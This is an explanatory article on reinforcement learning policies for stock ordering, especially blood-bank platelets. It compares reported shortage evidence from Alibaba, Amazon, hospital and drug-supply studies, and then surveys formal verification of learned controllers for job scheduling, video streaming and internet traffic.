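# Unsafe behaviour of reinforcement learning policies in practice: supply shortages, their causes and formal guarantees

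## How a learned policy orders stock, and what counts as a shortage

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. Training produces a *policy*, which maps what the system observes to an action and is now usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning suits stock ordering because each order changes what will be on the shelf when the next one is due. Researchers have been applying it to this problem for more than twenty years.

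A learned policy can score well on average and still let supplies run out. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a paper about a software tool for checking learned policies, gives the hypothetical example of a policy that orders too little on certain days, "leading to dangerous shortage periods". No confirmed case has come to light of a learned policy causing a shortage that harmed a patient. The evidence on the subject comes from live operation, tests on past data, simulation and calculation on mathematical models, which carry very different weight.

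Gross's case is a blood bank that orders platelets, the cell fragments that make blood clot. Platelets are unusually hard to stock because they keep for only about five to seven days, while red blood cells keep for months. In *Blood Platelet Production*, Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk divide patients into two groups: people with cancer or blood diseases, who should get young platelets, and trauma and surgery patients, who can receive any that have not expired.

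Stocking too few platelets may put lives at risk, and stocking too many wastes volunteers' donations. A single transfusion, known as a pool, takes platelets from five donors, and roughly half of demand is unpredictable, with planned operations making up the rest, according to *OR and Simulation in Combination for Optimization* (van Dijk, Haijema and colleagues, 2015). Blood banks have tended to stock too many. *Blood platelet production with breaks* (Haijema, van Dijk and colleagues, 2009) gave 15–20% as the usual share of platelets wasted in the United States and Western Europe at the time. In its calculations for one Dutch regional blood bank, a simple rule that tops the stock up to a set level, without machine learning, cut waste from 20% to 1% and shortages from 1% to 0.1%.

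### One order on a Monday morning

Suppose it is Monday and the bank has ten units of platelets. Four expire tonight and the other six expire on Wednesday night. The bank cannot order on Saturday or Sunday, which are its *closed days*, so nothing arrived yesterday or this morning. An order placed now will arrive tomorrow morning. The delay between placing an order and receiving it is the *lead time*.

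The *state* is the information used to decide how much to order, here the day of the week and the number of units at each age. The *action* is the number of units to order. The *reward* is usually the negative of a cost. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Managing Platelets in a Hospital Blood Bank* (Farrington, Utley and colleagues, 2023), this cost covers ordering, holding stock, running short and wasting units. A neural-network policy takes the state as a list of numbers and returns an order quantity.

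The age of each item needs to be recorded as well as the total, because the best order can differ between stocks of the same size. Haijema, Hendrix and colleagues (2012), in *Simulation to Discover Structure in Optimal Dynamic Control Policies*, computed the best possible orders for a platelet bank and listed some for Wednesdays that open with 14 items in stock. When one item is on its last day, five have four days left and eight are fresh, the best order is 3. When six are on their last day, two have four days left and six are fresh, it is 7.

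A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the mathematical object that holds all this together. It consists of:

- a set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* when the action is *a*;
- a reward for each state and action.

"Markov" means that the probabilities for tomorrow depend only on today's state and action, not on earlier ones. The policies that Gross studies are similarly *memoryless*. Given the same state, the trained network always places the same order.

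Monday's order cannot help Monday's patients, who depend on the ten units already there. Its effects begin on Tuesday and run on for as long as the new units last, so a policy that looked only at the immediate reward would have no reason to order anything. Reinforcement learning deals with this by maximising the *expected discounted reward*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots+\gamma^N r_N\right]$$

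Here *r*₀ is the reward for the first step, *r*₁ for the second, and so on up to step *N*, which ends the episode (one run of the simulator). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over random demand. The formula includes a shortage only as a cost to be weighed against other costs, and contains no rule against running out.

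Gross trains the network with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO runs the current network through a batch of simulated decisions, estimates whether the rewards that followed each action were better or worse than expected, and adjusts the network's weights to make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. It also limits how much one batch can change those probabilities, so that a stretch of unusual demand does not ruin a working policy.

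The network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons and was trained for 25,000 episodes of up to 100 simulated days each, or up to 2.5 million days (nearly 7,000 years) of ordering platelets. No blood bank can supply that much experience, so the network learns in a simulator, which makes the simulator's rules very important.

### Shortages, stockouts and the morning delivery

A *shortage* is demand that the stock on hand cannot meet. A *stockout* is the stock reaching zero. The two often come together, and it is easy to treat them as one event, but they can come apart in both directions. Here are three days of invented numbers, in which no unit expires:

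| Day | Opening stock | Demand | Unmet demand | Left at close | Next morning's delivery | Stock after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Monday has a shortage, because two requests go unmet. Seven new units arrive by Tuesday morning, so checking the shelf then would not reveal the shortage. The shelf is empty only on Thursday morning, although every request on Wednesday was met.

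Over these three days, the bank failed to meet 2 of 20 requests, or 10% of demand. It had a shortage on one of the three days, or 33% of days. Its *stockout rate*, the share of days that end with no stock left, was 100%. All three figures correctly describe the same period, so comparing two ordering policies using a different measure for each could be badly misleading.

Published studies measure shortages differently. Van Dijk and colleagues report them both ways for another Dutch blood bank, and in one simulated scenario the result is 0.35% of demand but 0.95% of days. The second figure is larger because a day counts in full even if the bank is only a pool or two short. Farrington and colleagues count days, and note that on such a day the hospital would have had to place a rush order. Whether a shortage in a model would leave a patient without platelets depends on how quickly somebody can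 find them elsewhere, which ordering models generally leave out.

Another kind of figure gives the chance that something happens at least once within a period. This chance grows with the length of the period. If a shelf has one chance in a thousand of being bare on any given morning, and the mornings are independent, the chance of at least one bare morning in 100 days is nearly 10%.

The opposite failure is *outdating*, the expiry of stock before anyone uses it. It too is easily confused with something else, in this case a full shelf. Gross uses full storage as a sign of potential waste, but a full shelf of fresh platelets may well be used in time.

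### The platelet model

Gross adapted the model from the 2009 paper on production breaks. It represents a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands, where demand is about 144 pools a week. One unit in Gross's version stands for four pools, which is enough for four transfusions and contains blood from twenty donors.

Grouping the pools in fours keeps the computation feasible. Van Dijk and colleagues estimate that solving the problem pool by pool takes around 10¹⁴ operations for each simulated week. With the grouping, Gross's version has 1,684,220 states, few enough for a computer to find the best possible policy and compare the learned policy with it.

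Stock falls into five age classes, from units with one day left to units with five, and the bank can hold 30 units in total. From Monday to Friday the policy may order any whole number of units that would not take the stock on hand plus the order above 30. At weekends it can order nothing, so Friday's order has to last until Tuesday's delivery. Demand continues all week. Each day's figure comes from a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent requests, with these averages:

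| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 36 |
| Pools | 26 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 26 | 7 | 13 | 144 |

The model cuts off daily demand at 20 units. Without this cutoff, Poisson demand would exceed 20 units only about once in ten thousand weeks even on Wednesdays, the busiest day.

Each day, the policy first places its order. The bank then meets the day's demand, using its oldest stock first. It discards any unused units on their last day, and the remaining units age by one day. Finally, the order arrives as fresh stock with five days left, ready for the next morning.

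On the Monday above, the bank has four units about to expire and six with three days left. Suppose the policy orders eight more. If demand is 7, the bank hands out the four old units and three of the others, so nothing expires and it starts Tuesday with three older units and eight fresh ones. If demand is only 3, one old unit expires and the bank starts Tuesday with 14. If demand is 12, two units' worth of requests, or eight transfusions, go unmet, and the bank starts Tuesday with just the eight fresh units. The model drops unmet requests instead of carrying them over to Tuesday.

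The penalty charges five points for each unit short and one point for each unit wasted. Gross applies it to the averages that the demand distribution implies, before the day's actual demand is known:

$$\text{penalty}=5\cdot\sum_{k=0}^{20}p_k\max(0,\,k-\text{stock})+1\cdot\sum_{k=0}^{20}p_k\max(0,\,x_1-k)$$

where *p*ₖ is the probability that demand is *k* units and *x*₁ is the number of units on their last day. For our Monday, the chance that demand exceeds ten units is a little under 7%, and the expected shortage is 0.13 units, which costs 0.64 points. The expected waste among the four old units is 0.17 units, which costs 0.17. The total is 0.81, and Monday's order does not affect it at all. The order shows up only in the penalties for Tuesday and after.

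The five-to-one ratio comes from the Dutch study, which set the cost of a missing pool at €750 and a wasted one at €150. Van Dijk and colleagues describe this as a managerial trade-off. It reflects how much worse the managers considered a shortage to be than waste, and was not derived from patient outcomes. A policy trained on these costs therefore weighs shortages against waste according to the managers' judgement.

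The original model treats a day as a single step, but Gross splits it into two, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are 100 days, a little over 14 weeks. The 2.9% chance of an empty shelf that Gross computed for the trained policy is the risk over that period. Discounting also applies per step. Gross sets the discount factor γ at 0.99, which is about 0.98 per day, so a penalty one week ahead keeps 87% of its weight and one at the end of the 100 days keeps about 13%.

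"Empty" also has a narrow meaning here, which is zero stock after the morning delivery, as on Thursday in the invented example. That can happen only when no delivery comes, either after a closed day or after a weekday on which the policy ordered nothing. It is serious because a new order cannot arrive before the next morning, so every request that day goes unmet, which on an average Monday would be 26 transfusions. But a bank can turn patients away on a Wednesday, receive its delivery on Thursday morning and never count as empty. The chance of an empty shelf is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a shortage, and could be well below it.

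The model is fairly close to a real blood bank in outline, but less so in some details that affect shortages. If hospitals request pools one at a time and independently, Monday's demand averages 26 pools with a standard deviation of about 5. In Gross's version the requests come in blocks of four, which keeps the average but doubles the standard deviation to about 10. Other things being equal, the modelled bank should run short more often than a real one with the same stock.

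Serving the oldest units first ignores that fresher platelets are preferable for some patients. In the Dutch data, 96 of the 144 pools requested each week were for patients who should preferably get platelets no more than three days old, and the original model penalised giving them older ones. Gross's version has one kind of demand and no such penalty, so a cancer patient who receives a pool on its last usable day counts as fully served.

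The five-day limit is also outdated for some platelets. Van der Meer (2016, *Transfusion Medicine*) reports that in 2013 the Dutch blood service switched to a seven-day limit for platelets stored in an additive solution, which it supplied at the time to hospitals in one region. The two extra days make it easier to hold a reserve without wasting it, so a shortage risk computed for five-day platelets will probably be too high for a bank that stocks seven-day platelets.

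## Shortages recorded under learned ordering policies

The strongest evidence on shortages under learned policies comes from online retail, where companies have used such policies to place real orders. The studies of platelets and medicines rely on past data and simulation. The retail evidence is less useful to blood banks because a shortage in an online shop usually means a lost sale, and companies tune their policies to that loss.

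### Live operation at Alibaba and Amazon

The largest deployment is at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that by October 2025 was ordering every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its shopping platform. The policy covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, with separate, regular decisions for over a million product-warehouse pairs. Alibaba aims to retrain it every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data.

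For each product, a neural network uses recent and forecast demand to set a target for total stock, including deliveries already on their way. Alibaba then orders enough to reach the target. If the target is 500 units, with 320 in the warehouse and 100 in transit, it orders 80. This structure discourages obvious mistakes, such as a large order for a product that is already well stocked, but it does not rule them out, because the network can in principle learn any target, including one that is much too low.

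Alibaba judges the policy by its stockout rate and by *turnover time*, which is average end-of-day stock divided by average daily sales and shows how long a typical unit sits in the warehouse. The company does not count unmet demand directly because it cannot see how many people would have bought a product that had run out. A day when the last customer bought the last unit therefore raises the stockout rate as much as a day when hundreds of customers found the product sold out.

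Alibaba first tried the policy in July 2024, on 10% of its imported products. Xie and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in these products with the change in the other 90% over the same period. The stockout rate fell by 0.83% and turnover time by 9.53 days. The stockout rate is a percentage of days, so the 0.83% probably means 0.83 percentage points, or about three fewer days out of stock a year for each product in each warehouse. The paper does not give the initial stockout rate.

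Alibaba picked the products in the pilot because they were doing badly, so some of the improvement may well have happened anyway. Suppose a product's stockout rate varies randomly between 5% and 15% from month to month. If a manager picks it after a month at 15%, the next month will probably be better whatever policy places the orders. Comparing it with the other products removes changes that affected everything, such as a quiet season, but does not remove this effect.

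The main rollout came in April 2025 and covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left too few products under the old system for the same kind of comparison, so Alibaba simulated what the old system would have done that month, using the company's actual delivery delays and gaps between orders. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, and the stockout rate showed "no distinguishable difference". Xie and colleagues do not report the two stockout rates or a margin of error, so readers cannot tell how large a rise would have counted as distinguishable.

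The old system was also an algorithm. For some products it was an earlier version of reinforcement learning, and for others a forecast followed by a standard optimisation. The April result therefore compares the new policy with older software, and does not show how often experienced people would have run out of stock.

Better ordering can reduce stockouts or the amount of stock a company holds. Alibaba gained mostly from holding less stock. It valued the reduction at 350 million yuan, or 7% of an assumed total of 5 billion, with a yearly saving of about 13 million yuan in the cost of capital. Its training objective favoured this result. In one set of tests, Alibaba treated a reduction of one percentage point in the stockout rate as equivalent to cutting turnover time by about two days. On that scale, the pilot's improvement in stockouts was equivalent to less than two days, while holding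 less stock cut turnover time by nine and a half days. A blood bank would presumably care more about preventing shortages than reducing stock, and the Tmall results do not show how far the same method could cut shortages if stockouts were given much more weight.

In July and August 2025, after the rollout, Alibaba's turnover time for imported products was 20% lower than in the same months of 2024. On stockouts, Xie and colleagues report only the company's statement that the rates did not get noticeably worse. They chose these months because Tmall had no major promotions then, which makes the two years easier to compare. However, the comparison therefore leaves out the periods when demand jumps and warehouses with little stock are most likely to run out.

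Amazon ran a better-controlled experiment than Alibaba but did not report stockouts. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes a 26-week trial of 10,000 products, in which Amazon randomly assigned some to a learned policy and left the others with its existing ordering system. Random assignment avoids the problem with Alibaba's pilot, because one group could start out worse off only by chance. Products under the learned policy had about 12% less stock (±6 percentage points), with no statistically significant change in revenue.

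Revenue is some evidence about shortages. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15–23% of customers were willing to delay a purchase when an item was out of stock, so a large increase in empty shelves should have reduced revenue. But the paper gives no margin of error for revenue, so we don't know how large a loss the trial could have missed. Cheap products can also run out often without much effect on total revenue. And a customer who finds one kettle out of stock may buy another, which leaves revenue intact, while a patient who needs platelets has no substitute.

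Madeka and colleagues reward their policy for cash flow, which is the revenue from sales minus the cost of buying stock. There is no separate penalty for running out, so a missed sale lowers the reward only by the revenue lost. That is reasonable for consumer goods such as kettles. Gross's platelet model, by contrast, has a penalty for every unit short.

Human buyers at Alibaba used to receive recommendations from an algorithm and could ignore them. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies a newer system in which the algorithm's recommendation was final. The system combined deep reinforcement learning with a model of supplier behaviour, including how long suppliers take to deliver and how much of an order they deliver. According to the paper's abstract, which gives no figures, the algorithms beat human buyers on both out-of-stock rates and stock levels. *When Retail Buyers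 Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, attributes part of the advantage during the disruption of early 2020 to people's tendency to overreact to risk.

Xie and colleagues also list JD.com, another Chinese retailer, among the large deployments. Qi and colleagues described its system in *Management Science* in 2023. Madeka and colleagues explain that JD.com's network learns to predict the orders that would have been best in hindsight. Because it learns from worked examples rather than by trying actions and collecting rewards, it is only related to the policies discussed here, and its record would be little evidence of how they fail.

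### Platelets and medicines, without real orders

The platelet study by Farrington and colleagues comes closest to real hospital conditions. They trained policies on daily demand from University College London Hospital in 2015 and 2016, then tested them in simulation on the hospital's 2017 demand. The best policy, trained with PPO, had shortages on 2.7% of days, or about ten days in the year. The policy never placed a real order, so no patient was affected. The result shows what would have happened if the hospital had followed the policy and everything else had gone as the model assumes.

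In a second experiment, Farrington and colleagues used simulated demand. They took a replenishment problem from an earlier study, drew daily demand at random with a different average for each day of the week, and tested the policies on 1,000 simulated years. PPO had shortages on 3.2% of days, or nearly 12 a year. Comparing the two experiments does not show that real demand is easier to meet, because their demand patterns differed. Also, if days are independent, a count of about ten shortage days would typically vary by around three from year to year by chance.

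The simulated problem was small enough for the researchers to compute the best possible policy, which is rarely feasible. PPO's average daily cost was only 0.3% higher, yet its policy still ran short about once a month. This suggests that most of those shortages came from the costs the researchers chose and the unpredictability of demand, and few from poor training. The paper gives no shortage rate for the best possible policy, so this is an inference, but two policies with nearly the same cost in such a small problem probably behave similarly.

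Average waste was 0% in both experiments. A hospital that wastes no platelets and runs short ten times a year could probably hold a little more stock before any of it expired, but the cost formula discourages this by adding a cost for every unit held. Whether ten shortage days a year are too many depends on how quickly a rush order arrives. Farrington and colleagues call the task simplified and note that in reality some units arrive partly aged and some requested units are never transfused.

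The paper reports shortages only for PPO, although it also tested four ordinary ordering rules and the same demand would have allowed a fair comparison. Those rules cost more on average than PPO. A rule can cost more because it runs short more often or because it holds more stock, and the two would matter very differently to a hospital.

The Dutch blood service, Sanquin, lists another platelet study among the chapters of Wemelsfelder's 2025 dissertation, *Optimizing the blood supply chain*. The chapter uses deep reinforcement learning to decide how to stock and allocate platelets. The 92% reduction in shortages mentioned in the dissertation's abstract comes from a different part of the work, which uses a conventional optimisation model to match red blood cells to patients, so it is not evidence about a learned ordering policy.

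*Drug Inventory Control* (Stranieri, Archetti and colleagues, 2023) directly compares learned ordering policies with a person, using a simulation of a new drug from Bristol Myers Squibb. An outside manufacturer makes the drug and takes 12 months to deliver it. The drug keeps for another 12 months, and up to 10% of each order may be unusable. If a policy orders too little in January, the shortfall appears the following January, when another year of orders is already on its way.

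The researchers compared PPO with the company's own method, in which a planning manager with several years' experience can override a standard calculation. Both methods used the same information. They ran 1,000 simulations of six years each and excluded the first and last years from the scoring. PPO made 11% more profit, mostly by holding less stock. The company's method kept more than 100 units in the warehouse at all times, while PPO let the stock fall below that.

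The human method met all demand in every month. PPO fell short during the final peak in demand, by no more than 10 units, or half of one standard 20-unit batch. The published chart shows each month's average across the simulated runs, so the shortages in the worst runs could have been considerably larger. For example, the average would be 10 if half the runs had no shortage and the others were 20 units short.

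In this simulation, a lost sale forfeits the price of 30 and adds a penalty of 10, while storing one unit for a month costs 1. With these values, PPO learned a policy that risks a few lost sales to save on storage. The planning manager evidently preferred to avoid that risk. Stranieri and colleagues call the difference "both expected and intentional", because drug companies generally prefer extra storage costs to unmet demand. In effect, the manager was pursuing a goal that the reward left out. The 11% rise in profit is therefore a slightly odd measure of success, because some of it comes from accepting a risk that the company had chosen to pay to avoid.

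*Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Inventory Control Policies for Pharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Stranieri, Kouki and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same company, compared PPO with two conventional rules, one that tops stock up to a set level and one that orders according to projected stock. The main case raised the cost of a lost sale to 100 per unit. All three methods cost less on average than the human planners' method, but their costs varied more. The planners avoided lost sales by paying to hold more stock. The conventional rules contain no neural network, so the leaner stock and more variable costs seem to come at least partly from minimising average cost, whichever method is used. The researchers suggest adding safeguards for periods when demand is very uncertain.

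### Where the claim of "dangerous shortage periods" comes from

None of these studies describes the failure in Gross's introduction, a policy that systematically orders too little on certain days. Farrington and colleagues do not break their shortages down by weekday, and the drug policy's shortfall came at a peak in demand. The sentence in Gross's paper notes that neural networks are hard to interpret and makes three claims about safety, each with its own reference. It cites an earlier paper on COOL-MC for the general claim that learned policies can behave unsafely. It gives as the reason that penalties often cannot express complex safety requirements, and cites an article in which Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward number is not enough.

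Gross gives one reference for the shortage itself, *Platelet Inventory Management in Hospital Networks* by Valizadeh, Abbasi, Nguyen and Hosseinifard, published in *Transportation Research Part E* in 2026. Its abstract describes a proposed framework for ordering platelets, not an investigation of shortages at a working hospital. Gross also cites the paper twice in the preceding paragraphs, for the points that platelet ordering suits reinforcement learning and that an MDP can represent it. The citation for the shortage may likewise only indicate the setting of the example.

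So the sentence is best read as a warning about what could happen. Gross writes only that policies "can" behave this way, and gives no hospital, date or number of unmet requests. The warning is plausible, since a blood bank with closed days could easily order too little before them. But quoting it as a finding that learned policies have caused dangerous shortages claims more than Gross does. The trained policy's 2.9% chance of an empty shelf is not a recorded shortage either, because Gross computed it from the platelet model.

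### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The table sets out the results on shortages, with live operation first.

| Study and setting | Kind of evidence | Shortage measure | Result for the learned policy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: Alibaba pilot, July 2024 | Live operation | Share of days ending with no stock | Down 0.83% | Change in other imported products |
| Xie and colleagues: Alibaba rollout, April 2025 | Live operation against a simulation | Share of days ending with no stock | No distinguishable difference | Simulation of Alibaba's older algorithms |
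| Madeka and colleagues: Amazon, 26 weeks | Randomised live trial | None (revenue is an indirect sign) | No significant change in revenue | Amazon's existing system |
| Liu and colleagues: Alibaba's earlier system | Company study | Out-of-stock rate | Lower, with no figure in the abstract | Human buyers |
| Farrington and colleagues: London hospital, 2017 | Past data | Share of days with a shortage | 2.7% | No shortage figure for other policies |
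| Farrington and colleagues: invented demand | Simulation | Share of days with a shortage | 3.2% | No shortage figure for other policies |
| Stranieri and colleagues: new drug, 2023 study | Simulation | Average units short in a month | Up to 10 at the final peak | Human planning, with no shortage |

Alibaba's 0.83% is a change in its stockout rate, while 2.7%, 2.9% and 3.2% are levels, so comparing them does not show that Alibaba's policy is the safest. A fall of 0.83 percentage points could be from 5% to 4.17% of days or from 30% to 29.17%. Alibaba's stockout rate could be lower than the London hospital's shortage rate or many times higher.

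Farrington and colleagues' 2.7% is the share of days with a shortage, while Gross's 2.9% is the chance of at least one empty morning in 100 days. If the risk were the same each day and independent between days, the first figure would imply a chance of over 93% of at least one shortage in 100 days, and the second would imply a chance of about one in 3,400 of an empty shelf on any given morning. Even when converted to the same period, the two figures count different events, unmet demand in the first case and an empty morning shelf in the second.

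Converting the results to the same measure would still not make them comparable, because the policies face different problems and learned from different costs. The London policy orders for one hospital, the Tmall policy for a very wide range of products, and the drug policy for a market that it can resupply only after a year. Running short on 3% of days may be an excellent result if the problem is hard and the shortage penalty modest, but a poor one if the problem is easy.

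Comparisons within a study are much safer, because both policies face the same demand. The two that involve people had opposite results. Alibaba's algorithm ran out less often than human buyers, while PPO ran out more often than the drug company's planner. The most likely explanation is that the people ordered differently. The drug planner deliberately kept a large reserve. Alibaba's buyers held more stock than the algorithm and still ran out more often, which suggests that they stocked the wrong products or ordered at the wrong time. A learned policy has plenty of room to improve on ordering like the buyers', but it may simply reduce a reserve like the planner's.

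### What companies leave out

The live results also come from the companies that use the policies. Alibaba employees co-wrote both Alibaba papers, and almost everyone who wrote the Amazon paper worked at Amazon. The results may still be right, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, including the choice of problem products for the pilot. They also say that all published accounts of large deployments, including their own, omit many implementation details because of corporate confidentiality. Stockout rates are commercially sensitive, which may be why the paper reports only how they changed, not their levels.

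A bigger gap is probably the policies that nobody wrote about. A company that tries a learned policy, runs short of stock and returns to its old system has little reason to publish the result. Xie and colleagues call the record of deep reinforcement learning in inventory "mixed", and mention that Alibaba stopped testing PPO at scale because another method generally did better. Columbia Business School, where one of them teaches, says in its article on the work that many AI inventory systems fail in practice, with counterintuitive decisions and unreliable performance after deployment. These general remarks do not establish that any particular product ran out, but they do suggest that the published deployments overrepresent successes.

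Even an accurate average stockout rate can hide a serious shortage. If 3,000 of Alibaba's million product-warehouse pairs were out of stock every day for a month, they would add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. That may be tolerable for a retailer, but a blood service with the same average would need to know which hospitals had run out.

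## Unsafe behaviour reported in computing, electricity, medicine and chatbots

Some computing researchers have searched directly for situations in which a policy fails, rather than relying on averages. They write a rule that any sensible policy should follow, then use a program to look for an input that makes the policy break it. The program may find such an input, called a *counterexample*, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

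*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to policies that schedule computing jobs, stream video and control internet traffic. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) extended it with a new tool, whiRL. Both teams tested trained networks on their own computers, not policies in live service. They warn that their results depend heavily on how each network was trained, and that some of the systems have separate checks that can override a bad decision.

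The counterexamples from these searches also show only that failures are possible, not how often they would occur. Gross's 2.9% for the platelet policy, by contrast, is a probability.

### Job scheduling

DeepRM is a policy that shares out a cluster of computers among waiting jobs. At each step it can start one of the jobs in its queue or wait. Kazak and colleagues tested the version that its developers had released, on a cluster with 10 units of processing power and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps. They checked four rules:

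| Situation | What DeepRM should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cluster free, five small jobs waiting | Start one | Can fail |
| Whole cluster free, one large job waiting | Start it | Always does |
| Cluster full, five small jobs waiting | Wait | Can fail |
| Cluster full, five large jobs waiting | Wait | Can fail |

The first failure is most like a shortage, because jobs go unserved while half the cluster is idle. The other two matter less if the surrounding software prevents jobs that don't fit from starting.

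Kazak and colleagues found part of the cause in the network's inputs. DeepRM receives a kind of picture of the cluster, and many different sets of numbers in it can describe the same level of use. Some of these numbers seem to matter only for displaying the system to people, yet changing them alone can turn a good decision into a bad one.

When Eliyahu and colleagues tested a retrained version, three of the four rules failed again, including both rules about a full cluster. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then showed that these failures were not rare exceptions. They proved that when five identical jobs are waiting, the network always scores starting the second job higher than waiting, so it never waits, even when the cluster is too full to start any job. They attributed this to a poorly learned policy biased towards the second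 job, but did not explain where the bias came from.

Their proof conflicts with the failure in the first row of the table, since a policy that never waits would not leave five small jobs idle. The 2019 and 2021 papers probably tested networks from different training runs or represented the inputs differently. Either way, a result for one trained DeepRM network may not hold for another.

### Video streaming

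Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality of streamed video, is the closest of these systems to a blood bank. The viewer's device keeps a stock of downloaded video, called the buffer, and uses it up as the video plays. If the buffer runs out, the video stalls. Before each segment of about four seconds, Pensieve picks one of six quality levels. Higher quality looks better but takes longer to download, so the buffer is more likely to run out.

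Kazak and colleagues checked whether Pensieve follows two rules. It should choose the highest video quality when the buffer is well filled and recent downloads were fast, and the lowest when less than four seconds of video remain and recent downloads were slow. They ran 160 searches for each rule, using a different history of download times in each search, and found that Pensieve broke both rules. In 55 of the counterexamples to the first rule, it chose the lowest quality. Breaking the second rule is more serious, because requesting higher quality on a slow connection can empty the viewer's buffer.

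Eliyahu and colleagues checked Pensieve's behaviour over whole videos instead of single decisions. They found videos 12 to 36 seconds long that Pensieve would stream at the lowest quality from the second segment to the end, even though every segment was downloading quickly. They found no video of these lengths for which it would keep choosing higher quality while the connection stayed slow.

The second result does not necessarily contradict the one from 2019, because a single bad choice breaks the 2019 rule, while only an unbroken run of them breaks the later one. A blood bank that ran short every Monday and recovered every Tuesday would pass a test like the later one.

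Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve is too cautious on good connections because its reward function has a very high penalty for stalls. They also found that, very early in training, the network learned the rules it would eventually satisfy. This fits their explanation, since a large penalty should have a quick effect, but they do not report testing it by retraining Pensieve with a smaller penalty.

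If they are right, a blood bank with a very high shortage penalty should expect to keep too much stock. The drug-ordering policy in the previous section, which had a modest penalty for lost sales, kept too little.

More training does not reliably remove such failures. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) checked two sizes of Pensieve network at several points during training. One rule was that a slight rise in measured connection speed should never lower the picture quality by three or more levels. In the larger network, violations became less common as training went on, but a few remained at the end. The larger network also failed some checks it had passed earlier, because each round of training changes the whole network and can undo good behaviour.

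A pass therefore applies only to the network as it was when checked. Alibaba aims to retrain its ordering policy every month and a half, so it would have to repeat any such check at least eight times a year.

These differences were hard to see from the reward. The two networks earned almost the same reward throughout training, although the larger one had nearly four times as many parameters. When Zangooei and colleagues checked the smaller network, about 45% fewer checks timed out at the ten-minute limit. An operator who needs to check a policy may do better to use the smallest network that performs well enough.

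### Internet traffic

Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Sending too fast causes the network to drop some of the data, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. Michael Schapira, one of Aurora's developers, also co-wrote the papers by Kazak, Eliyahu and Amir.

The checking software could not handle one of the mathematical functions in Aurora's network. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced the function and retrained the network, which then earned a similar reward to the original. They found two failures in this version:

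- In excellent conditions, with no lost data and almost no delay, Aurora could keep lowering its speed until it reached the minimum, and then stay there.
- When the network was dropping a large and varying share of the data, Aurora could hold its speed instead of slowing down.

The first comes closest to the failure in Gross's introduction, a policy that systematically orders too little. It is a lasting undersupply that the policy causes by itself, with nothing wrong in the network around it. The same group had checked whether Custard, an earlier controller from Aurora's developers, could get stuck at a low speed on an otherwise empty connection, and found no way for this to happen. However, that search covered only the simplest case, in which the controller sees exactly the same conditions at every step.

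The second failure concerned a single decision, so it did not show whether Aurora might never slow down. Eliyahu and colleagues found no such case in sequences of up to eight decisions, and their search for nine timed out after 24 hours. Amir and colleagues then reported a proof that Aurora would always slow down eventually, which took four and a half hours to compute.

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, showed that this proof was wrong by checking the same rule with their own tool and finding a counterexample. Aurora can keep sending at the same speed or faster while no more than half of its data gets through. Yang and colleagues say that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake, and attribute it to an error in translating the rule into a form the software could check. Amir and colleagues also reported a proof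 that Aurora always speeds up eventually in excellent conditions. This conflicts with the first failure above, which Yang and colleagues' tool also found.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the point at which Aurora reliably slows down. They used the ratio of data sent to data received, which is 2 when half the data gets through. With an upper limit of 100 on this ratio, the rule held only if every recent reading was above about 50. Taken at face value, this result means that Aurora reliably slows down only when more than about 98% of the data is being lost.

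Large swings in lost data, however high or low the average, are probably a better explanation for the failure of the network that Yang and colleagues tested. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until all of them earned about the same reward. Some copies failed only when the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. Readings between 50.11 (Yang and colleagues' exact figure) and 100 can never differ by that much, because 100 divided by 50.11 is just under 2, so those copies would not fail in that range.

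For other copies, whether they failed depended on the level of the ratio rather than how much it varied. Amir and colleagues concluded that policies with the same expected reward in training can behave very differently in unfamiliar conditions. At a blood bank, for example, one ordering policy could run short after a volatile week and another after a busy week, even if both had the same average cost.

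### Electricity grids

Electricity is harder to store than platelets, since supply has to match demand almost from moment to moment. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) present 39 simulated tasks for testing learned policies on this problem in *RL2Grid*. They developed it with grid operators, including RTE, which runs the French transmission network.

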